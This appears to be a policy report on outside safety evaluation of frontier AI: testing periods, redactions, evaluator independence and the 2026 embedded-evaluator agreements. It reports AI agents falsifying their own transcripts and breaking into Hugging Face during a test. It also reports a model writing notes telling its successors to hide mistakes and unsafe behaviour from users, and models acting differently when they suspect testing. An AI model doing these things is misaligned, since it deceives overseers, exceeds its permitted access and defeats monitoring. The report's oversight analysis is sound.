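| 7 August, revised 13 August | The same 285, after two more days of analysis | Comments and redactions on 12 August and another invitation |
| 19 August, revised 21 August | About 1,300, close to complete | Comments and redactions on 20 August, more redactions and final edits on 24 August |

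The investigators had planned two days of visits but added more. They learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which became one of the report's three main takeaways.

In this case, stating a limitation seems to have led directly to more access. Twice the investigators told OpenAI in a draft that their data was incomplete, and both times OpenAI invited them back. OpenAI had a good reason to, because the published report would otherwise have contained the same warning. This pressure is less useful to an evaluator that publishes on launch day, since the developer has no time left to respond.

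OpenAI was generous in other ways. It raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which let them use AI agents to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. It also let them speak in some depth with nine of its researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or send prompts to the main model involved. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.

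### What changed before publication

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30 of these, so they paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. They also noted that OpenAI had removed details of how it had trained and used the main model.

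A smaller redaction concerns how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because the software they ran in had reset. The investigators first calculated that resets had wiped out 7.5% of the agents' running time, but they thought this overstated the lost activity and put the loss at 3–4%. OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers can't check the lower figure, though the difference hardly matters to the conclusions.

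The report opens with a "redaction summary statement", according to which OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions" except where the text notes otherwise. If OpenAI and the evaluator had not agreed on how to describe an important redaction, readers would have learned from the statement that something was missing. This is useful because a developer can keep information secret without hiding that it is important.

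The changes in wording are harder to judge, because without the earlier drafts readers can't tell which edits corrected the report and which only softened it. OpenAI's comments went beyond confidentiality, and in response the investigators made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these changes probably made the report more accurate, since OpenAI knew its own systems better than the investigators did. When OpenAI searched again for the writers of those 15 messages, it found six, while the investigators had found three.

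The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that METR's need for good relations with companies influenced the report, as in the Frontier Risk Report. They also knew that their work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They still stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

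OpenAI read six versions of the outside investigators' report in three weeks and drew on their investigation for its own report. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report until both came out on 26 August.

The edited report still hurt OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* credits the report with laying the groundwork for "the first great national panic over AI safety". Jacob Coxon resigned from his research job at Anthropic days after the report appeared and warned publicly that AI might wipe out humanity.

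One of the investigators also wrote a personal post that week, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which called the attack "an absolutely wild incident" and "a major warning shot". The post shows that publication review of a report need not stop investigators from giving their opinions elsewhere. It isn't evidence that OpenAI had such language removed from the report, because people are usually blunter on their own blogs than in a joint report.

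### Whether dependence softens criticism

Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to their private models voluntarily and that "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". He thought short testing windows and limited access were "downstream of this problem". If so, evaluators' dependence on companies leaves them short of time and also makes it harder for them to complain.

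Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, made a similar argument in comments to Reuters. She said that without agreed standards, developers could control the access evaluators depend on, which gives developers leverage over what gets reported. In her view, evaluators know "explicitly or implicitly" that they give something up for this access.

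Even without a threat from the developer, an evaluator who expects a sentence to cause trouble can leave it out of the first draft, and the omission won't appear in any redaction statement. Neither Chan nor Chowdhury gave an example of a finding that an evaluator had dropped for this reason. The best evidence is what METR itself acknowledged about the Hugging Face report and the Frontier Risk Report.

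METR was thinking of the public as well as itself. If developers stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, the public will learn less about those incidents, so a slightly softer report could be worth it if it keeps future investigations possible. But METR makes that trade on behalf of readers who can't see what they are giving up. The same argument also applies to every later report, so an evaluator who accepts it needs some limit on how much to concede.

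METR can reasonably reply that it discloses the review, notes important redactions and stands by its findings, as Sato did for the GPT-5 report. Unlike some evaluators, it also takes no payment. An evaluator that wanted to mislead its readers would have little reason to invite them in a footnote to question its judgment calls.

This is a better defence of METR's honesty than of its independence. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and without OpenAI's data it could not have investigated the agents' reasoning at all. In the footnote, the authors say they made some choices with future access in mind, but they don't say which. The findings, which they explicitly defend, still deserve a good deal of weight. Their praise for OpenAI's cooperation as "an excellent precedent" deserves less, because praise has little downside for an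 evaluator and helps the relationship.

Some commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* were more suspicious. One compared the exercise to an earlier inquiry at OpenAI, which the commenter considered close to a cover-up. Another agreed that the limits were surprising but noted that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more information. A company that only wanted a cover-up would probably not have helped them show that their first set of transcripts was inadequate.

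### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators also depend on a developer's employees, who can explain what the data means and argue for more access. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR's main technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. He told the Wall Street Journal he had raised concerns internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outsiders could not see the company's intellectual property.

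Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to the Journal, the company suspected them of leaking information about its models' design to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to him on the messaging app Signal. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt, who wrote the Hugging Face report with two others. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking confidential information to the press.

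OpenAI said it fired all three for breaking "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information they had mishandled. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

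The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, without giving details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
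- Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal on keeping models' reasoning readable with Greenblatt, but said that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets first.
- Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, she said, and had opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

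The case does not show that OpenAI punishes evaluators for their findings. All three were employees and had duties to the company that outside evaluators don't have. Wang's account of her dismissal doesn't involve an evaluator. OpenAI also signed a new agreement with METR in November. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers may not know all of it.

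The firings at OpenAI suggest that working with an evaluator can be risky for an employee. Korbak and Balesni both said that OpenAI had cited their contact with outsiders. OpenAI's reply partly supports them. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company as saying that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that OpenAI saw this work as part of the problem. The researchers may still have broken a legitimate rule in doing it.

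Other employees may become more cautious whether or not OpenAI was right to fire the three researchers. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness and did not name the colleagues, but their caution would be understandable if they don't know what the three did wrong. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies in which the researchers asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

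Clear rules would help evaluators as well as employees, because an evaluator who gets a short answer can't easily tell whether the employee knows little or is afraid to say more. Apollo's November terms provide part of what's needed. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Employees can speak to Apollo with less fear of causing a leak, but OpenAI gains some control over whether the public hears what they said.

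## Minimum testing times in standards and law, and whether practice followed

Since July 2025, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has given at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as a suitable time for most safety evaluations. None of the testing periods disclosed since then has clearly lasted that long.

### The European Code's 20 days

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risk" (the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society) from their most capable general-purpose models. The Code sets out one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary, so a company can refuse to sign and show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed.

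Appendix 3.4 requires developers to give the people who evaluate a model enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk and the evaluation method, including how new the method is. The appendix gives the example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods.

The Code's figure of 20 business days is only an example, so it is less binding than a legal minimum. A developer could give an evaluator ten days and argue that the tests were familiar and needed little preparation. Charnock and colleagues overstate this when they write at one point that the Code requires 20 business days for most evaluations.

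The 20 days also cover more than testing. An evaluator that designs its tests before it has the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, could spend part of that time preparing and need the model for fewer than 20 days.

Appendix 3.4 applies to a developer's own staff as well as to outsiders. Appendix 3.5 adds that independent external evaluators must also test the model, with adequate access, information and time. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, the drafters kept this requirement mandatory despite earlier discussions about removing it. There are two exceptions:

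- The developer can show that the model is at least as safe as an earlier one whose risks it has reason to consider acceptable. Among other conditions, the new model must not score higher than the old one on quick, up-to-date benchmarks.
- The developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

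A small update could qualify for the exemption on safety grounds, but a model that does much better than its predecessors should not.

The Code also addresses obstacles other than short testing time. Evaluators should have enough computing power to repeat tests and run several at once, and engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that lower scores. Developers may not store or analyse an evaluator's test data without permission. METR had this kind of problem four months later, because the connection that displayed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning did not guarantee that OpenAI would keep no copy.

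### What evaluators should get besides time

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum to which METR staff contributed, sets out "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it says evaluators need enough technical access to assess what they are testing. It also recommends giving them the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation), information about the model's training, the developer's own test results and any known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues cite only the Code for the 20-day figure, and they criticise both documents for not stating concretely when an evaluator needs each kind of access.

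They proposed three access levels to fill this gap. Each combines access to the model, information about it and time.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and raw reasoning text, several checkpoints, a version without refusals | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal test results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
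| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning and the probability of each output token | Adds the developer's test methods and the settings for the model's tools | At least 20 business days | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | Adds a full view of the model's internal calculations | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Exceptional gains in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

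AL1 is meant to match what the Code calls "best practice", and Charnock and colleagues consider it the least a signatory should provide. Yet they also found that evaluators usually get days rather than weeks. By that account, developers often allow less testing time than even AL1, the lowest level, calls for.

Better access can make up for some of the missing time. For example, an evaluator may want to measure how often a model picks a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question. If the true rate is 50% and the evaluator can only ask repeatedly, 100 attempts give a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. If the developer reveals the probability of each output token, the evaluator can read the rate for a one-token answer from a single attempt. Token probabilities help much less with long tasks, where the result depends on thousands of tokens and on what the model's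 tools return.

Some kinds of access take extra time to use. An evaluator that can fine-tune a model has to prepare training examples, and one that receives full internal reports has to read them. Charnock and colleagues therefore warn that extra information is less useful to an evaluator with only a few days. They also do not think any one kind of access can fully replace another.

### How disclosed testing compares with the norm

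Evaluators and developers have reported testing times in calendar days, working days and weeks. Converting these to business days, at five per week, allows a rough comparison with the Code.

| Evaluation disclosed since July 2025 | Business days | Share of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5 | 15 | 75% |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 10 | 50% |
| British institute, Claude Opus 4.5 | 6, or 8 if it counted working days | 30% or 40% |
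| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | 6 | 30% |
| British institute and Apollo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At most 5 | At most 25% |
| CAISI, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 5 each | 25% |
| British institute, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 15% |

GPT-5's testing period came closest to the Code's figure, and matched it if METR kept its access until launch day. Charnock and colleagues similarly found that no company appears to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

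The final Code can't have been the reason, though. By miclchen's dates, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, the day the European Commission released the Code. OpenAI could have seen earlier drafts, but METR had already had about three weeks with o3 that spring. Every period disclosed since GPT-5 is half the Code's figure or less.

The table does not prove that any developer broke its commitments. The British institute's test of Opus 4.6 addressed one narrow question and may not have needed four weeks. Several figures count only the days of active testing, and may leave out time spent on preparation or analysis. A developer may also have given four weeks to an evaluator that never published its dates. But if four weeks were normal, at least one of these nine evaluations should have lasted that long. Testers were still complaining in July 2026 that they got days instead of weeks.

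The developers' own guidance is less demanding than the Code. In August 2025, a month after the Code came out, an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), described how its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate". That lets the developer decide when an outsider is needed, whereas the Code requires outside testing except in listed cases.

### Where the 20 days came from

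METR published its caveat on o3 in April 2025, and the final Code, with its figure, followed in July. The Code's drafters had taken up testing time before then. The second draft, which came out on 19 December 2024 according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), would have committed developers to giving all evaluators "enough time". METR's statements on GPT-4.5 and o3 came too late to have prompted the drafters to consider the subject, but its caveat on o1-preview, from September 2024, was early enough to have done so.

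Evaluators' later statements could still have affected the 20-day figure. The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025 and written feedback closed on 30 March, but the drafters were still due to meet stakeholders after that. METR published its report on o3 more than two weeks after written feedback closed. If the third draft already included the figure, METR's caveat on o3 played no part in it. If the drafters added the figure in the spring, they could have read both the caveat and the Financial Times report on OpenAI's shortened testing.

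Appendix 3.4 gives no source for the figure. Appendix 3.5 uses the same number as an example of how long a developer might keep open a public call for evaluators. Finding an evaluator and testing a model are very different tasks, so the drafters may have chosen four working weeks simply as a convenient round number.

METR's technical advice is a more plausible influence on the Code than its complaints. METR designed its 2024 protocol for a small team to finish in about a month, which is close to 20 business days. It had also advised evaluators to look for bugs and refusals that make a model seem weaker than it is, and the Code has a similarly worded provision for developers to support this work. These similarities suggest influence, but other evaluators work this way too, and the drafters could have learned it from any of them.

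Around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the drafting, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one statement. The drafters were independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, according to a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute. One reply to the consultation objected that giving outsiders sufficient time and largely unrestricted access went far beyond existing norms, and another wanted outside assessment to be voluntary, but the drafters kept both the outside tests and the provision on testing time.

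Later proposals drew on the evaluators' statements. Charnock and colleagues cite both METR and the American and British institutes' report on o1 when they argue that short testing periods make elicitation shallow. They also thank Lucas Sato of METR for comments on their paper. Three months later, a submission to the European Commission mentioned the same two evaluations.

### Requests to lawmakers

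That submission concerned evaluations that the Commission itself can order under the AI Act. Developers could not simply refuse these, unlike the tests they arrange themselves. Under a draft regulation from March 2026, the Commission could demand a model's weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It could also make the developer switch off any logging that might track the tests. The draft left the length of an evaluation to the Commission's discretion.

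Uuk (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, asked for evaluation time to match the model's complexity and risk. He cited METR's o3 report and the institutes' report on o1 as evidence that thoroughness depends on how long evaluators have access. He proposed no number of days, but wanted longer periods for models with systemic risk or when the appointed experts ask for more time, and wanted the Commission to be able to extend an evaluation at any stage.

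The power to extend a testing period may be more useful than a longer period set in advance, because evaluators often learn that they need more time only after seeing their early results.

Uuk also asked for stricter independence rules, which could make experienced evaluators harder to find. Under his proposal, the Commission's experts could have no current ties to any developer of general-purpose models, including arrangements for computing access. Read literally, that could rule out METR, which accepts free tokens from the companies it evaluates. He proposed a transitional period until August 2028, but it would excuse only past ties.

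Apollo Research's main request to governments is for deeper access. In May 2026, three months after declining to assess Claude Opus 4.6, it set out the case in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, written with AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing. Apollo argued that evaluators must now assume that models recognise tests and that this affects every result based on outputs alone.

Its best evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI on the model o3. Researchers edited the model's reasoning text to see whether believing it was being tested changed its behaviour. When they removed passages in which o3 suspected a test, it took covert actions in 24.2% of cases, up from 13.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who can only read a model's answers can't run this experiment, even with more time.

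A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of its own model, Mythos Preview. The model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, but its activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer, suggested unspoken awareness in 6.5%. This measurement is less direct than the experiment on o3 because it depends on how well Anthropic's tools interpret those numbers. Still, it suggests that an evaluator who relies on the reasoning text would miss most of the awareness.

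Apollo made three requests of companies and governments:

- Evaluators should get at least the raw reasoning text, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, relevant tools and the model's activations.
- If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of tests by altering its activations, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.
- Outside evaluators should get any kind of access that the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

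None of these is a minimum testing time. Access equal to that of the developer's own testers would give evaluators better tools, but the developer could still limit their testing to three days. Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 suggests that it needs both better tools and enough time.

Apollo Research said unreliable tests could undermine the aims of rules including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53, which became law in 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must report with each new frontier model how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require outside testing or set a minimum time for it. A developer can therefore comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluator, or by naming one without saying how long the evaluator had to test the model.

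### The case against a fixed period before release

Some evaluators doubt that a longer testing period before release is the right goal. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn and METR have both pointed out that a dangerous model could do harm before outside evaluators usually get access to it.

Even a developer that follows the Code's example in full could leave much of this earlier period uncovered. Suppose internal use begins 60 days before release, as METR initially assumed for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Twenty business days is 28 calendar days, so an evaluator who finished on launch day would have started 32 days after internal use began. Covering all 60 days would take about 43 business days, more than twice the Code's figure, and would still miss training.

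This matters more for some risks than for others. The Code lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Terrorists can usually get access to a model only after its release, unless someone steals it, so testing before release can still prevent the harm. Loss of control can begin as soon as a developer lets a model act inside the developer's own systems. Cyberattacks can come from people using a released model or from a model the developer is still testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

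Hobbhahn's argument is therefore strongest for the risk Apollo specialises in. It gives less reason to shorten SecureBio's tests for biological misuse, which assess what future users could do with a model.

A single minimum time also suits some tests better than others. Twenty business days would be generous for METR's time-horizon measurements but might be too few for an evaluator that must devise a new test because the model recognises the old ones. Under the Code, the time depends on how novel the method is, but the developer decides how much extra time to allow for a new one.

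METR now prioritizes assessing a developer's risks as a whole, as in its Frontier Risk Report covering February and March 2026. That assessment was not timed to a launch, so no company could cut it short by releasing a model. But a model finished in April would have to wait for the next assessment, unless METR or someone else tested it separately.

The Code's second draft included another way to start testing earlier. Developers would have assessed a model at milestones during training, for example each time the computing power used had grown two- to fourfold, and again before using it internally. They would also have told evaluators about upcoming tests before the final training run began, so that evaluators could design new tests before receiving the model.

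## The 2026 agreements that place evaluators inside the companies

A longer testing period before release would not show outsiders what a model does during training or internal use. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, records or staff. By mid-November both had agreements with outside organisations, but on very different terms.

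### From pledges to negotiations

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their laboratories. Anthropic pledged to give them the access of an employee, and Amodei said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would also give outsiders "employee-like access". According to Reuters, OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

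OpenAI also wanted companies and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise, because an employee who notices something odd can usually look into it without negotiating a new agreement.

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. The signatories wanted evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. There is no clear public case of a developer cutting off an evaluator for speaking out, but the request for protection suggests that the signatories saw this as a real risk.

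At the end of September, President Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures. The accord is one page long and has no rules for these evaluations, so a company could satisfy it with a much weaker arrangement than Altman had promised. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

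In private, the companies offered less than they had pledged. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies worried that reports could reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators could take them to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Staff might say less to an evaluator while a colleague is watching, and the bar on working at two companies would be awkward for METR, which works with both.

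Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. Both replies can be true even if the companies had asked for more control earlier in the month, because Anthropic's covers only some of its talks and OpenAI's describes its current position.

Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, according to one source. Reuters published its report the following week, so the publicity came too late to have caused that progress.

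On 14 October, METR published conditions for this kind of work. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR has also proposed three assessments of the risk that humans lose control of AI:

- The alignment assessment analyses incidents inside the company and asks whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment.
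- The control assessment asks whether the company's own AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- The third assessment measures how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its scheme on 15 October, the day after METR published its conditions. Reuters describes three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
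- Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can challenge these in public.
- Evaluators in the third tier get access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as in the second.

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. In March, METR had one researcher inside Anthropic, for a three-week exercise.

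Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can have only narrowly defined categories of information removed. METR may then tell readers what kind of information is missing and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the information itself.

Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Excluding the first two probably matters little for most safety questions, but excluding the architecture could matter more. If a company designed a model to do more of its reasoning in internal calculations and less in readable text, an evaluator who read the text would learn less about the model's intentions. METR might notice this in tests but be unable to find out why.

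SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review. Anthropic has said it requires such approval because new evaluators first need to learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. That reason applies less well to SecureBio, which had already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review. Waiting until then may be a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason not to annoy Anthropic in its review.

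Amodei's pledge of publication "without editorial control" therefore applies to METR, apart from redactions, but not yet to SecureBio. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. A month later, it said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It was also in talks with Hugging Face.

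Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag that banks get teams of examiners with decades of established process. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, because they would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Krell did not mention that bank inspectors also work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is there by invitation.

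METR could use AI agents to get through more material, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation, but the agents are not a full substitute for staff. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

### OpenAI's four agreements

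On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It agreed a separate task with each organisation instead of setting up general tiers like Anthropic's.

Apollo's is the largest project with a published timetable. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. OpenAI had already seen signs of this in GPT-5.6 Sol, which started to write notes during training with instructions for its successors to conceal mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, another report based on TechCrunch.

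Apollo will assess four claims that thezvi quotes from OpenAI's announcement: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish one report on the training claim and another on the remaining three.

For this, Apollo gets relevant code and datasets, and records of training runs that include the model's available reasoning and the rewards it received. It can also send prompts to intermediate checkpoints. But this access covers only the models, periods and claims that Apollo and OpenAI have agreed on. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, though not simply because it is unfavourable.

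The limits affect some of the claims more than others. One clear attempt at subversion would disprove the claim that models have not tried it during internal use, but Apollo could not confirm the claim without knowing about the models and months that OpenAI left out of the agreement.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will check OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without properly doing the task). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of any of the four agreements. Transluce's staff will have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will be able to read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts of earlier runs and documents in which OpenAI argues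 that its models are safe.

Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing power and provides equipment and office space. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

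Before 2026, evaluators usually described limits on their time or access in a cautious sentence or two, and there was no public sign that they had a right to say more. Transluce has announced that it will account for every request. Apollo also has the right to explain the limits on its work. It calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. A developer that refuses a request under these terms should expect the refusal to become public.

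Transluce still cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. If Transluce found something alarming in an internal model, it would tell the committee but could not tell the public, even though testing internal models is one of the main reasons for placing evaluators inside companies.

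METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but they had not settled its scope when OpenAI made the announcement.

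Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to outside evaluation. It specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and will help OpenAI monitor training runs and fix undesired behaviour. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz called this something like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

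| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Access | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, third tier | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | No end date reported | No approval needed; METR can challenge redactions publicly |
| Second tier at Anthropic | Not reported | More information than the first tier | Not reported | No approval needed; evaluators can challenge redactions publicly |
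| SecureBio at Anthropic, first tier | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Limited to a narrow investigation | One review | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models subvert safeguards | Agreed models, periods and training records | Four months | Own conclusions; OpenAI can redact evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Six weeks | Own report; OpenAI can redact; nothing on internal-only models |
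| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | Not reported | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Not reported | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

The two OpenAI projects with a known length are much longer than earlier tests. Transluce's lasts six weeks (about 30 weekdays, including Christmas and New Year) and Apollo's lasts four months (more than 80 weekdays), whereas METR had about 15 business days with GPT-5. Time is therefore less of a problem in these agreements than the limits on what evaluators may see and whom they may talk to.

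### Talking to OpenAI's staff

Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that Apollo must send any follow-up on confidential information through OpenAI.

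Apollo also needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence before it can publish what employees say. These rules lower the risk of leaks but make it hard to raise a concern discreetly, because OpenAI would find out about any serious conversation between Apollo and an employee it hasn't authorised. Few employees are likely to try so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom said the company had cited their contact with outsiders.

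Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to have permission to talk to employees. She thinks interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. The two restrictions make each other worse, because an evaluator who can't see who is discussing a problem doesn't know whom to ask for an interview.

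OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the list, and that it has a process for giving them statements about things they have learned informally. These measures are more useful to an evaluator who already has a lead than to one who doesn't know that a problem exists.

### Whether this is "employee-like" access

When Transluce announced its pilot, it wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce had no obvious reason to understate its access, and it had strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

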